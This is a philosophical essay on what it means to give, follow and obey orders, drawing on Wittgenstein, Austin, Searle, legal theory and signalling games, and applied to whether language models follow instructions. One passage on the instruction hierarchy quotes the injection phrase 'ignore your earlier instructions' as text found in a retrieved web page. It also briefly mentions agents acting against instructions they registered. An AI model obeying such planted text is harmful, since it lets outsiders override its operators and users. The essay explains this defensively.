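# Orders, Obedience and Rule-Following: Whether AI Systems Follow Instructions

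## What it means to give, follow and obey an instruction

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagines a language whose only words are "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam" (§2). A builder uses it to get stones from an assistant in the sequence he needs them. When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings the kind of stone he has learnt to bring at that call. The language consists entirely of orders, with no questions or reports.

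The builder can be compared with someone who types a question to a chatbot, adds that the answer must have exactly three sentences, and gets three sentences back. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that its developer has trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to respond to instructions. Almost everyone would say that the builder's assistant followed an instruction, but people disagree about the model. Some say that it followed one too, and others say only that its output happens to match the instruction.

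The disagreement raises older questions about what an order is and what it takes to follow a rule. Wittgenstein compared following a rule with obeying an order, and argued that the concept of an order would lose its purpose if nobody ever obeyed one. Testing these ideas on people or machines requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from philosophers who were not thinking about machines.

### Orders, requests and advice

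The grammar of a sentence does not determine whether it is an order. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that someone who says only "go" may be ordering, advising or begging. Wittgenstein noticed that "Five slabs" can report what is in the pile or tell someone to fetch them, possibly in the same tone of voice. He thought the difference lies in the part the words play in the exchange. He also imagined a language in which every command took the form "Would you like to...?"

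The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, classes orders, requests, advice, invitations and pleas as directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. An order differs from a request mostly in the speaker's standing. A general who asks a private to clean up the room is in all likelihood giving an order, while a private who asks the general is making a suggestion or a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar account, in which only a person who commands speaks in her capacity as someone in authority. In an example from Austin, two people are on a desert island, and one tells the other to go and pick up wood. The other replies, "I don't take orders from you," because the speaker lacks the authority that a ship's captain would have.

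An order (or command) is usually an utterance by which someone with a claim to authority tells another to do something. But Searle mentions an armed robber, who holds no office yet can order his victims to raise their hands because he has a gun, whereas an unarmed man could only ask. Whether a threat can take the place of authority is a familiar problem in legal theory.

Advice and orders offer different reasons for acting. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes wrote that a man commands when he says "Do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and gives counsel when he argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes also inferred that commands aim at the commander's own benefit. That looks wrong, since a parent who orders a child away from the fire is thinking of the child, but his distinction between the reasons still holds. Someone who receives an order is supposed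 to have a reason to act simply because it was given, whereas someone who receives advice can ask whether it is good advice.

"Instruction" is the broadest of these words. It covers any directive that tells someone what to do or how to do it, with or without authority behind it, so a recipe and a wardrobe's assembly leaflet both contain instructions. "Answer in exactly three sentences" is an instruction, but it is also an order only if the user has some authority over the model. Since it is far from clear what would give a user that authority, "instruction" is the safer word for what people type into chatbots.

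### Between the call and the slab

An order's conditions of satisfaction are what would have to happen for it to count as carried out. Uptake occurs when the hearer recognises that someone has given an order and understands what would satisfy it. Compliance is behaviour that matches an instruction, whatever produced that behaviour. Obedience is the narrower case of doing something because it was ordered.

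A builder's calls to his assistant show the differences between what would satisfy an order, uptake, compliance and obedience. The builder calls "Slab!" while a saw is running, and the assistant doesn't hear him. What would satisfy the call is definite, but there is no uptake. The builder calls again when the saw has stopped. This time the assistant hears and understands that he is being ordered to bring a slab, but he goes on eating his lunch, so there is uptake without compliance. At the third call he brings a slab, but he complies without obeying, because he had already decided to clear that stack out of his way and would have brought the slab no matter what the builder shouted.

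He might also have carried the slab over while the saw was running, without hearing the order. Compliance can therefore occur without uptake too, so a slab in the right place, or three sentences on a screen, is weak evidence about what led to it.

Theorists disagree about whether the builder gave an order when the saw drowned him out. Austin called the conditions for such acts to go right felicity conditions, and he recognised two ways of failing them. In a misfire, as on the desert island, the speaker fails to perform the act. In an abuse, the speaker performs it defectively. An officer who orders an attack while hoping that his men will ignore him has still given the order, though insincerely. Austin held that a warning requires uptake, meaning that the audience must hear the words and take them in a certain sense. By the same reasoning, the builder only tried to give an order. *Speech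 Acts*, a survey by Harris, Fogal and Moss, describes a rival tradition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. For Grice's followers, a speaker performs a directive simply by producing an utterance with the right intention. If the hearer recognises the intention, the speaker has also communicated, and if the hearer then acts, that is a further success. On this view, the builder gave an order but failed to communicate it.

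The disagreement about the saw matters little here, because neither side makes obedience a condition of giving an order. Austin treats the response as a second act, by another person, that cannot count as part of the speaker's act. He also distinguishes "I ordered him and he obeyed" from "I got him to obey", which suggests that the speaker used inducements or pressure in addition to the order.

### Fitting a rule and following it

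Suppose a model's answers to simple questions nearly always run to three sentences, whatever the user asks for. A user who tells it to write exactly three sentences will get them. The output is in accord with that rule, meaning that it fits the rule whether or not the rule plays any part in producing it. To follow a rule is to let it guide one's behaviour and to have it as a standard by which that behaviour is correct or mistaken.

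Searle uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to show how an instruction sets a standard. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists have the same words on them. Suppose both say "bacon", but the man has taken pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops". The husband can't correct his by editing his wife's list. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has to match the world, and the husband has to make the world match his. An instruction works like the husband's list, and someone who follows it treats a mismatch as a fault in what they did.

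A person can follow a rule without having it in mind. Wittgenstein observes that someone could learn chess by watching, working up from simpler board games, without learning or formulating a rule. In his view, pushing a piece across the board is a chess move because of the circumstances, the playing of a game, and not because the player has the appropriate thoughts and feelings. If a player does not need to recite the rules inwardly, it is unfair to demand that a chatbot do so. But Wittgenstein also suggests that someone who acts on the call "Slab!" in the right way thereby understands it, and he adds that a rod and a lever make a brake only together with the rest of the mechanism. It is therefore fair to ask how much of the mechanism a language model has.

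The obvious first test is to change the number. If the user asks for four sentences and then for seven, and gets four and then seven, habit no longer explains the match. The model may still have picked up some other pattern that matches the rule for every number tried. This is hard to exclude because of a paradox about rules: any finite run of behaviour fits more than one of them.

### Three ways orders might depend on obedience

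People who say that orders depend on obedience may have any of three claims in mind:

- An utterance is an order only if the hearer obeys it.
- There can be orders only if people, in general, often obey them.
- There can be an order only where obedience is at least possible.

The claim about each single order is plainly false. The claim about orders in general is the contested one.

### How a language model comes to respond to instructions

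Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, which contains an earlier version of the builder example, describes a child who learns the builder's calls much as an animal learns to do things, by "example, reward, punishment". After a long pretraining stage that works differently, developers train language models in a way that looks a little like this.

During the long pretraining stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and keeps adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the next word or piece of a word. The trained network can continue almost any text. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in the text. The developer then trains it on example instructions paired with good answers, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

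After training on examples, the model is trained with rewards. It generates several answers, each answer gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can reflect people's preferences, often through a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Where software can check the answer, a program can assign the score. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used such programs for constraints like a maximum number of sentences. They raised one small model's score from about 29 to about 45 per cent on kinds of constraint absent from its training.

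The program measures only compliance, so when models with this training are asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, they tend to keep to the constraint and write a worse recipe, whereas many other models would do the reverse. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on one range of numbers and tested them on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then limits of 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. A person who understood "at most thirty sentences" would presumably need no further lessons for "at most ten". The result is what one would expect if the training had instilled something narrower than the rule, but it does not prove this, because it is an average over many sorts of constraint and tight limits may simply be harder to keep.

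Developers also train models on whose instructions should count. In one session a model may receive text from its developer, from an operator (a business that has built a product on the model), from a user, and from web pages or files that it retrieves. The instruction hierarchy is the developer's intended ranking of these sources, which places some, such as developer and operator, above others, such as user and retrieved text. If a bank has restricted its chatbot to banking and a customer asks for a poem, the model should follow the bank's instruction. If a retrieved web page contains the words "ignore your earlier instructions", the model should treat them as part of the page and carry on. A model can fail to follow the ranking. The ranking is also the closest thing these systems have to an answer for Austin's castaway, who wanted to know who was entitled to give him orders.

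### What could count as evidence

Conceptual argument can establish what following and obeying require, and whether anything about a machine rules them out in advance, but not what a particular model does. Legal theory and formal models of signalling help support the claim that orders in general need obedience. Legal theorists have long asked how much disobedience a legal system can survive, and in the signalling models a signal gains its meaning as senders and receivers adjust to one another. This work might even give a rough idea of how much obedience is enough.

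Behavioural experiments measure compliance, and by varying the instruction they can rule out luck and habit. Experiments on a model's internal activity can better distinguish following an instruction from merely acting in accord with it. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to test whether it carries information about the instruction. They can then alter the activity and see whether the output changes. A change would be evidence that the instruction helped produce the output, but not that it served as a standard of correctness. Reports of deployed agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, cover conditions that laboratory tests don't fully reproduce. They could show a model registering an instruction and then acting against it, which would be uptake without compliance, but investigators usually have to reconstruct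 such cases from logs.

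## Wittgenstein's argument that orders would lose their purpose if none were obeyed

Wittgenstein's remark about orders comes in the middle of a discussion of people who talk to themselves. In §344 of the *Investigations* he asks whether one could imagine people who never spoke aloud but still said things to themselves in the imagination. He thinks it is too easy to answer yes on the grounds that these people would always be doing what everyone does sometimes. People judge that someone is talking to himself from what he tells them and from the rest of his behaviour, and they say it only of someone who can talk in the ordinary sense, not of a parrot or a gramophone.

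In §345 he turns to the principle that made the case look easy: "What sometimes happens might always happen." Orders are one of his two examples against it. The commentator P. M. S. Hacker (2019), in *Wittgenstein Meaning and Mind*, covers the remark along with the rest of §§243–427, which are mostly about sensation, thought and imagination. The orders are there to help with a point about inner speech, which may be why they get only three sentences. Written out in full, the argument goes something like this:

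1. People sometimes disobey orders.
2. What sometimes happens might always happen.
3. So people might always disobey orders, and nothing else about ordering would have to change.
4. But if nobody ever obeyed an order, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose.
5. So something else would have to change, and the principle in step 2 is unsafe.

Steps 1 and 4 are close to Wittgenstein's own words. He attributes step 2 to an imagined opponent and leaves the reader to supply steps 3 and 5.

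The principle in step 2 fails even in cases unrelated to language. Any ticket in a raffle may lose, but if the organiser draws the winner from the tickets sold, they can't all lose. So "each of these might be F" doesn't entail "it might be that all of these are F". Wittgenstein's point concerns sense as well as possibility. He compares the principle to the claim that if "F(a)" makes sense, then "(x).F(x)" does too, meaning that whatever one can meaningfully say of one case, one can meaningfully say of every case at once.

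### Nothing but false moves

His other example is that someone can make a false move in a game, but it doesn't follow that everybody could make nothing but false moves in every game. Suppose a beginner at chess pushes a bishop straight up the board. The move is false because other players move bishops diagonally, teach beginners to do the same and object when they don't. If everyone had always pushed bishops straight, nobody would have grounds for calling the move false, because that would be how bishops move. Even if the players owned a book that prescribed diagonal moves and went against it every time, it would be odd to say that the book contains the rules of the game they are playing.

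The parallel between orders and chess moves is looser than it looks. A player who makes a false move has failed to make a proper one, but an officer whose order a private ignores has still given it properly, and only the private has failed. If nobody obeyed, there would therefore still seem to be plenty of properly given orders, whereas if every move were false there would be no proper moves.

Wittgenstein could reply that the officer and the private are playing one game, since in §7 he counts both the builder's words and the assistant's actions as part of the "language-game". A private who never obeyed would then be like a player who never made a legal move. But a game in which one side always plays correctly still differs from one in which nobody does, so the chess example can't settle what would be lost if nobody obeyed.

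### Impossible or pointless

Step 4 can be read in two ways. On the impossibility reading, if nobody ever obeyed, there would be no orders, only noises that resembled them. On the pointlessness reading, people could still give orders but would have no reason to.

The surrounding text favours the impossibility reading. In §344 Wittgenstein asks what is imaginable, and in §345 he warns against misunderstanding "the logic of our expressions", which sounds like a warning about nonsense. The false-move example also fits this reading, since a game made up only of false moves is arguably not a game.

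The wording favours the pointlessness reading. Wittgenstein writes that the concept would have lost its *Zweck*, which both the original and the revised English translations render as "purpose". Something can lose its purpose and still exist. A farthing, for example, is still a farthing although shops no longer accept it. Wittgenstein could have made a stronger claim, as he does elsewhere in the book when he says that certain things are "not possible" or that people's sounds lack the regularity of a language.

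Wittgenstein's argument doesn't need the impossibility reading. To block the inference from "sometimes" to "always", he only has to show that something would be different if no order were ever obeyed, and the practice's loss of purpose is different enough. The further conclusion that there would be no orders requires another premise, such as that a concept with no purpose applies to nothing. §345 contains no such premise, and the farthing suggests that it is false.

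§349 describes a condition between good sense and nonsense. Some words, and the picture that goes with them, have a familiar application in ordinary circumstances but look naked when someone supposes a case without that application. This seems a fair description of a world without obedience, where people might know perfectly well what an order was but have no use for that knowledge.

### Customs and explorers

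In §199 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that there could not have been only one occasion in history on which someone obeyed a rule, made a report, or gave or understood an order. He calls these things customs, uses and institutions. For orders, he mentions giving and understanding but not obeying. Read strictly, the passage makes repeated understanding a condition of ordering, although people often cite it as if the condition were repeated obedience.

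§204 applies the same thought to games. Someone can invent a game that nobody ever plays, but it is much less clear that anyone could have done so if human beings had never played any games. The inventor relies on the games that people do play, because they allow others to recognize what he has written down as a game. An order that everyone ignores may rely on other orders in a similar way.

In §206 Wittgenstein compares following a rule with obeying an order, and says that people are trained to react to an order in a particular way. He then imagines an explorer in an unknown country with a wholly unfamiliar language, and asks when the explorer would say that the people there gave orders, understood them, obeyed them or rebelled against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by referring to the common behaviour of mankind. Because his question includes rebellion, the explorer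 must be able to recognise it, so obedience can't be the only behaviour that reveals an order.

The people in §207 are harder to interpret. They carry on the usual human activities and make what sound like articulate remarks, and if someone gags one of them, his actions fall into confusion, as ours would. But there is no regular connection between the sounds they make and what they do. Wittgenstein says that there is not enough regularity here to call it language, so these people have no orders either. This is plainly an impossibility claim, but it rests on the absence of any regular connection between sounds and conduct, which is much more than the absence of obedience.

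Suppose the explorer comes to a village where, whenever someone calls out a certain word, the hearer walks away. "Go away!" is a better translation of the word than "Come here!", which would imply that the villagers always disobey. Correcting the translation turns such regular disobedience into obedience. To conclude that everyone really disobeys, the explorer would need other evidence of what the word means, such as hearers who argue, make excuses, or sneak off when they see the speaker coming.

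In §208 Wittgenstein considers whether he is defining "order" and "rule" by means of "regularity". He replies that he would teach these words by examples and practice. He would tell a pupil to continue a pattern, and would influence him with agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. A pupil who continues the pattern is already doing what he is told. So people usually learn what orders are partly by carrying some out, though this leaves open whether someone could learn in another way.

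### The gap between an order and its execution

Obedience might also seem necessary to give an order its content. In §431 Wittgenstein voices the thought that there is a gulf between an order and its execution. The order itself is only sounds or ink marks, so something has to connect it with the particular action it demands. If obeying the order made that connection, an order that nobody obeyed would have no definite content.

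In §433, Wittgenstein considers trying to make an order clearer by adding more signs. Someone who wants another person to raise his arm raises his own to show what he means, but the other person still has to know that he is to make that movement. The speaker then points from himself to the hearer and makes encouraging gestures, which the hearer might also fail to understand. Wittgenstein says that at this point it looks as if the order were beginning to stammer.

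Wittgenstein denies that anything has to bridge the gulf between an order and its execution. In §458 he treats "An order orders its own execution" as a remark about grammar, though it sounds as if the order contained a forecast. If an order is "Do such-and-such", then "doing such-and-such" is what people call carrying it out. A man sent for a yellow flower can't justify his choice by reporting that this one gave him a feeling of satisfaction, because he wasn't sent for whatever flower would have that effect (§460). In §461 Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that an order anticipates the action that later takes place, and finds it empty because perhaps nobody will carry out the order.

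These points suggest that the content of a single order doesn't depend on whether it is obeyed. "Bring me a yellow flower" is an order to bring a yellow flower whether or not the hearer brings one. But the words need a use. Wittgenstein writes in §432 that every sign by itself seems dead, and that it is alive in use. He makes the same point in §454 about an arrow, which points only in the application that a living being makes of it.

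How much obedience the argument requires depends on what else people do with the words. Wittgenstein's builders use their words only to give orders. If the assistant had never brought a slab at the call "Slab!", it is hard to see what could connect the call with slabs. In English, people also use the word to report, complain, ask the price and write delivery notes, and those uses would survive even if every builder's assistant stopped fetching slabs. Hacker, in *I should have liked to produce a good book*, counts the thinness of the builders' language among the flaws of the *Investigations*. That language is a poor guide here because it consists only of orders, and so exaggerates how much an order's meaning depends on obedience.

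### Four peoples who do not obey

Suppose that one Monday every worker in a country refuses every order. A foreman tells a crane driver to lift a girder, and the driver answers that he knows exactly which girder is meant but won't move it. The foreman has still given an order, because there was uptake: the driver had to recognise the order to refuse it. Wittgenstein notes in §459 that people translate an order sometimes into action, but at other times into a proposition or a demonstration, and the driver has translated his into a proposition. The strike hurts because the foreman and the country depend on workers obeying orders on other days.

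An imagined people stopped obeying orders a hundred years ago but kept giving them. Parents tell their children to fetch water, and the children understand but stay where they are. These still seem to be orders, and again uptake makes them so. The children have learnt the words "fetch" and "water" from other uses and have heard from their great-grandparents how people used to respond to orders. Wittgenstein's phrase about a concept that has lost its purpose fits this people better than any other, because their orders once had a purpose.

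They probably could not go on like this for long. The parents would have little reason to keep giving orders, and "Fetch water!" might slowly become a way of grumbling about thirst. Once the children heard it as a grumble, they would no longer recognise it as an order, and we could fairly say that it was no longer one. These people have orders because their ancestors obeyed them, and will probably lose them now that obedience has stopped. Their historians would still need the concept of an order to describe those ancestors, so the concept would keep some use even after giving orders had become useless.

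Suppose a newly founded harbour authority tells ten ships where to anchor, and all ten captains read the notices, throw them overboard and anchor where they like. The authority has still given ten orders, because the captains recognised the notices as orders (uptake). They could do so because they have dealt with other harbour authorities, whose orders are obeyed. The new authority relies on that knowledge, much as the inventor of a game nobody has played relies on existing games.

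The captains might instead have ignored the notices because they didn't think the body had any standing. They would then be in the position of Austin's castaway, and the notices would be misfires. Whether the body could acquire authority while everyone went on ignoring it depends on how much obedience an institution needs, which legal theorists have discussed at length.

In an imagined tribe, nobody has ever done anything because someone ordered it, yet an explorer reports that the chief gives orders every morning. Punishment for disobedience would be the natural evidence for this report, but the chief would have to do all the beating himself, because anyone who beat a person on his command would be obeying an order. Children also couldn't learn what orders are by carrying some out, since that too would be obedience.

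If the tribe's only words are calls like those of the builders, the explorer should withdraw the report. Nothing connects the calls with one action more than another, and the tribe is like the people in §207. But suppose the tribe has a rich language for describing things, and stories in which gods command the rivers and the rivers obey. The chief addresses his people as the gods address the rivers. They reply that he is not a god and that they aren't going. He is clearly trying to give orders, and I see no reason to deny that he succeeds, except to save the impossibility reading.

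A further difficulty is that people could comply with orders without obeying them. They might always do what the chief says, but only after working out that they would have done it anyway. The chief would have little reason to complain, but his orders would have become what Hobbes called counsel. They would have lost their purpose if that purpose was to give people a reason to act simply by being given, but not if it was to get slabs moved.

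### Counterfeit coins

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *Dilemmas* against the inference that, because the senses are fallible, nobody can learn anything by looking, listening and touching. He observed that counterfeiters would have nothing to copy in a country with no coinage. If there were coins, forgers might be so skilful that a citizen came to suspect any coin he was handed. But he could not suppose that all coins were counterfeit, because there has to be an answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?"

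Ryle's argument, like §345, blocks a step from "any" to "all", and its conclusion is that something is impossible. It doesn't support the impossibility reading, because disobeyed orders aren't related to obeyed ones as counterfeit coins are to genuine ones. A counterfeit is a copy of something genuine, but a disobeyed order isn't a copy of an obeyed one, and the answer to "Disobedience to what?" is the order. A sham order, such as one an actor gives on stage, is closer to a counterfeit coin, and sham orders do seem to need real ones.

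Even Ryle's conclusion has to allow for genuine coins that no longer exist. If a government melted down every genuine coin and left only the forgeries in circulation, all the coins in the country would be counterfeits of coins that used to exist. The case of the people who stopped obeying orders a century ago is similar.

### Concave surfaces and false Vermeers

Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, attacked a family of such arguments. He objected to what he called the polar principle, which he found in the work of the philosopher Norman Malcolm. The principle holds that paired words such as "vague" and "clear" depend on each other, so if someone declares that all words are vague, "vague" no longer contrasts with anything and becomes useless.

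Grant imagines a world whose surfaces are all either flat or concave. Its inhabitants could easily have a word that they contrast with "flat" and apply to just the surfaces that English speakers call concave. The polar principle wrongly implies that they could have no such word, because their world has no convex surfaces. A word needs some contrast, but not one particular opposite with real instances.

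Grant's other example is closer to Ryle's. Art historians might discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures attributed to him. The phrase "genuine Vermeer" would then apply to nothing, and by the polar principle "false Vermeer" would have no meaning, even though it describes the discovery correctly. Grant explains that the phrase keeps its meaning because people contrast genuine and false in many other cases, such as banknotes, antiques and aristocrats. He concedes that "counterfeit" is different, since it means a copied coin. He also agrees with Ryle that a mistake nobody could even in principle discover would not be a mistake. But he objects that the coins were a poor analogy for Descartes's doubt about the senses, because Descartes believed that reason offered another way to discover such mistakes.

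These examples weaken one defence of the impossibility reading, which is that "disobeyed" would be meaningless unless "obeyed" applied to something. The tribe that has never obeyed can still contrast the response the chief gets with the response the gods get, or with wishes that come true and plans that somebody carries out. But §345 doesn't depend on that defence. A word for concave surfaces can still describe them in a world without convex ones, whereas the purpose of an order is to get someone to act, which contrasts elsewhere in the language can't do.

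### Miracles and spies

A year later, *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument* (Watkins, 1957) criticised a related argument that the philosopher Antony Flew had used to defend free will. Flew argued that a phrase like "of his own free will" gets its meaning from standard examples, such as a man who marries the woman he wants to, under no social pressure. Since the phrase has a meaning, he reasoned, such examples must exist, and a philosopher who says that nobody ever acts freely must be wrong or using the words in a new sense.

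Watkins replied that this argument proves far too much. By the same reasoning, there would have to be miracles because "miracle" has a meaning. But a word can get its meaning from a definition or from imagined cases, and "miracle" could have got its meaning either way. Another of his examples is "spy", which is hard to teach by pointing at spies, since much of a spy's work is not looking like one. It is conceivable that every convicted spy was innocent and that no spy has ever existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* adds that Flew's own bridegroom seems to be hypothetical, and would serve just as well to explain free will in a world where all marriages were arranged.

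In §345, Wittgenstein supposes that nobody obeys orders and considers what would follow. He isn't trying to prove that anyone has obeyed, which nobody doubted. An argument of Flew's kind would try to prove this by saying that "obedience" has a meaning and people learn it from examples of obedience, so some people must have obeyed. Watkins's reply would defeat that argument, because the tribe could learn the word from its stories about rivers.

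According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flew's later work separated the factual claim that certain cases occur from the claim that those cases are paradigms of the thing in question. The meaning of the word no longer has to guarantee that the cases exist. This division would suit orders too, since anyone can observe that people obey them, and nobody needs to derive that fact from the meaning of "order".

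Watkins ends his paper with a dilemma that is more troublesome for §345. If the standard examples define the word, he says, calling them examples is a tautology. If they only illustrate it, the claim is factual and someone may one day overturn it. A similar dilemma applies to step 4. If the purpose of ordering is by definition to secure obedience, it is trivially true that ordering fails in its purpose when nobody obeys. If the purpose isn't fixed by definition, orders might serve other purposes. A manager might give orders during a strike to have grounds for dismissals later, and a chief might give them to remind everyone of his rank. Whether such uses could keep the practice going without any obedience would then depend on what people are like.

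The factual side of the dilemma is the better choice. Step 4 then no longer seems logically necessary, but Wittgenstein needs only a reason to distrust the inference from "sometimes" to "always", and a well-founded claim about human beings provides one. The examples of the manager and the chief also show little. The manager can dismiss people only if a clerk does what he tells him, and the chief would soon have no reason to remind people of a rank that never got anybody to do anything.

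### What people happen to be like

There is some evidence that Wittgenstein would have accepted this. In §415 he describes his remarks as contributions to the natural history of human beings, observations that nobody has doubted and that go unnoticed only because they are always in view. Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, argues that §415, which has no obvious connection with the remarks around it, points to an important dimension of the later philosophy.

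In §142, Wittgenstein gives the example of a shopkeeper who puts a lump of cheese on a balance and sets the price by its weight. He says this procedure would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank suddenly for no obvious reason. The shopkeeper could still weigh the cheese but would have no reason to charge by the result. Wittgenstein adds that extremely general facts of nature often explain why a concept is important, and that people hardly ever mention these facts because they are so general.

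People commonly do what they are told, at least by those they recognise as entitled to tell them, and this looks like a fact of this sort. It makes the pointlessness reading of §345 more than a retreat from a bolder claim, since Wittgenstein makes the same kind of claim about weighing in §142. But cheese keeps its weight whatever anyone thinks, whereas people can decide to stop obeying, as the crane driver and his colleagues did. The fact that makes orders worth giving therefore depends partly on how people use orders. A foreman who gives absurd orders every day may make his workers less willing to obey his sensible ones.

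## How much obedience orders need: legal theory and signalling models

Drivers break speed limits every day, but the limits are still law. Legal theorists have had to explain how a law can remain law when people break it, and how much disobedience a whole legal system could survive. Their answers bear on the claim that there can be orders only if people, in general, often obey them. Game theorists and philosophers have approached the same claim with models in which signs start without meaning and acquire it as others respond to them.

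### Commands, habits and valid laws

The jurist John Austin, who lived a century before J. L. Austin, thought that laws were commands. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined a command as the expression of a wish by someone with the power and the intention to harm the hearer for not complying. He called the harm a sanction, and thought that the smallest chance of the smallest harm was enough. A command by this definition doesn't have to be obeyed. Austin required obedience only in defining the sovereign, whose general commands are the laws. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that doesn't habitually obey anyone else. So a particular law can exist even if people disobey it, as long as most of them habitually obey the lawgiver.

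H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) is still the best-known attack on this theory. A gunman like Searle's armed robber gives commands in Austin's sense, and his victims are obliged to raise their hands. But nobody would say they had an obligation to, which is what a law is supposed to create. Hart also argued that habit can't explain how authority passes from one ruler to the next. If a king whom everyone has obeyed for decades dies and his son makes a law on his first morning, nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son. Yet the law is valid, because people accept a rule about who succeeds. Old laws raise a similar difficulty. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, long after anyone could have been in the habit of obeying the Parliament that passed it.

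Hart replaced the habit with an accepted rule. A habit requires only that people behave alike, whereas a rule also requires at least some of them to treat departures as faults. This is close to the difference between acting in accord with a rule and following one. In Hart's account, a legal system exists when ordinary people generally obey its valid laws, for whatever reason, and its officials accept the rules that determine which laws are valid.

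Hans Kelsen, in his *Pure Theory of Law*, distinguished more sharply between a single law and the legal system. A statute can be valid before anyone has had a chance to obey it, and it stays valid when people break it, but only if it is part of a legal order that is by and large effective. If a revolution succeeds and people start obeying the new government, the old laws lapse unless that government adopts them, even those that nobody had ever broken. Kelsen conceded that a law loses its validity if nobody obeys it and no court applies it for long enough. Hart thought that this happens only in systems with a rule to that effect. Joseph Raz also held that a legal system exists only if it is generally effective, but he thought that whether a single law belongs to the system depends on the courts and other bodies that have to apply it, not on how many people obey it.

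"By and large" would be hard to turn into a percentage, because it is unclear what counts as an instance of obedience. A man who passes forty strangers in the street without robbing them has perhaps obeyed the law against robbery forty times. If we count this way, almost any legal system has an obedience rate above 99 per cent, including one that is about to collapse.

The legal view resembles the claim about orders in that one ignored law does no damage, but general disobedience does. We can also use it to decide the case of the harbour authority whose notices ten captains threw overboard. Kelsen would count the notices as valid from the first day if a parliament that people generally obey had set up the authority. Notices from a self-appointed authority would not have that backing.

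But according to these theorists, general disobedience destroys legal authority. A government in exile may keep issuing decrees that everyone at home understands and ignores. These are no longer law in force, but they are still recognisably decrees. Legal theory therefore supports the claim that authority needs general obedience, but gives little support to the stronger claim that orders would not exist without obedience. It also assumes that people already know what an order is.

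### Signs that start with no meaning

The philosopher David Lewis devised signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to show how signs could acquire meanings without an existing language in which to agree on them. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes the simplest version, which has two states of the world, two messages and two actions. Suppose a wall needs either a block or a slab. The sender can see which it needs and sends one of the messages. The receiver sees only the message and fetches either a block or a slab. Both players get 1 if the receiver fetches what the wall needs, and 0 otherwise.

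These rules don't link any message to a particular stone. Two ways of linking them always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. Once the players have reached one, neither can change strategy alone without doing worse.

A sender and a receiver can develop a signalling system through very simple learning. In a model Chen describes, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, containing a ball for each action. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn; otherwise, nothing changes. A few lucky early matches make the same choices more likely later, so the players can develop a signalling system that neither planned.

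Evolution can have the same effect. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied populations in which strategies that do better than average become more common. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises his view that meaning emerges when a population settles on one of several possible signalling systems. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports that a population almost surely reaches a signalling system when there are two equally frequent states. With more states, or unequal frequencies, it can settle into a mixture of types that communicate partly or not at all, though mutations would probably move it out of that mixture.

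In Lewis's signalling games, a message that makes no difference to what the receiver does has no meaning. *Communication and Representation* (2020) suggests treating Lewis's model as a "minimal model" of communication in general. If that is right, a system of signs needs some regular connection with behaviour, but this connection is not the same as obedience.

### Four assistants

Suppose Wittgenstein's builder, A, calls for a block, a pillar, a slab or a beam, each equally often and in no particular order. His assistant, B, brings one stone after each call. One can ask how often B brings the stone A called for, and how much the call reveals about which stone B will bring.

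Skyrms's measure of information can be used to calculate how much the call reveals. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) explains that it is the logarithm of pr(act | signal) / pr(act), the factor by which a signal changes the probability of an act. If B always obeys, a call of "Slab!" raises the probability that he will bring a slab from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the call carries 2 bits. Averaging over all the calls and all the stones gives the information that calls and stones share.

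| What B does | Calls he complies with | Information shared |
|---|---|---|
| Always brings the stone called for | 100% | 2 bits |
| Always brings the next stone on the list | 0% | 2 bits |
| Picks a stone at random | 25% | 0 bits |
| Is right 70% of the time and errs evenly | 70% | about 0.64 bits |

If the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, A's call for a slab raises the probability of a slab from 0.25 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of each other stone from 0.25 to 0.1. The average is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 1.04 − 0.40 = 0.64 bits.

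The assistant who works down the list brings a pillar for "Block!", a slab for "Pillar!", a beam for "Slab!" and a block for "Beam!". He never complies, but anyone who knows his habit can predict perfectly what he will bring. The assistant who picks at random complies with a quarter of the calls, though they make no difference to what he brings. So some compliance and a regular connection between calls and responses can each occur without the other.

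The assistant who always brings the next stone on the list, like the villagers who walk away at a certain word, suggests that the words have been mistranslated. If Wittgenstein's explorer translates "Slab!" as "Bring a beam!" and shifts the other three words in the same way, this assistant has obeyed every call. That is a simpler explanation than supposing that he defies every call to spite his employer. Retranslation doesn't help with the random assistant, who scores 25 per cent however the explorer pairs the four words with the four stones, and it would lower the score of the assistant who is right 70 per cent of the time.

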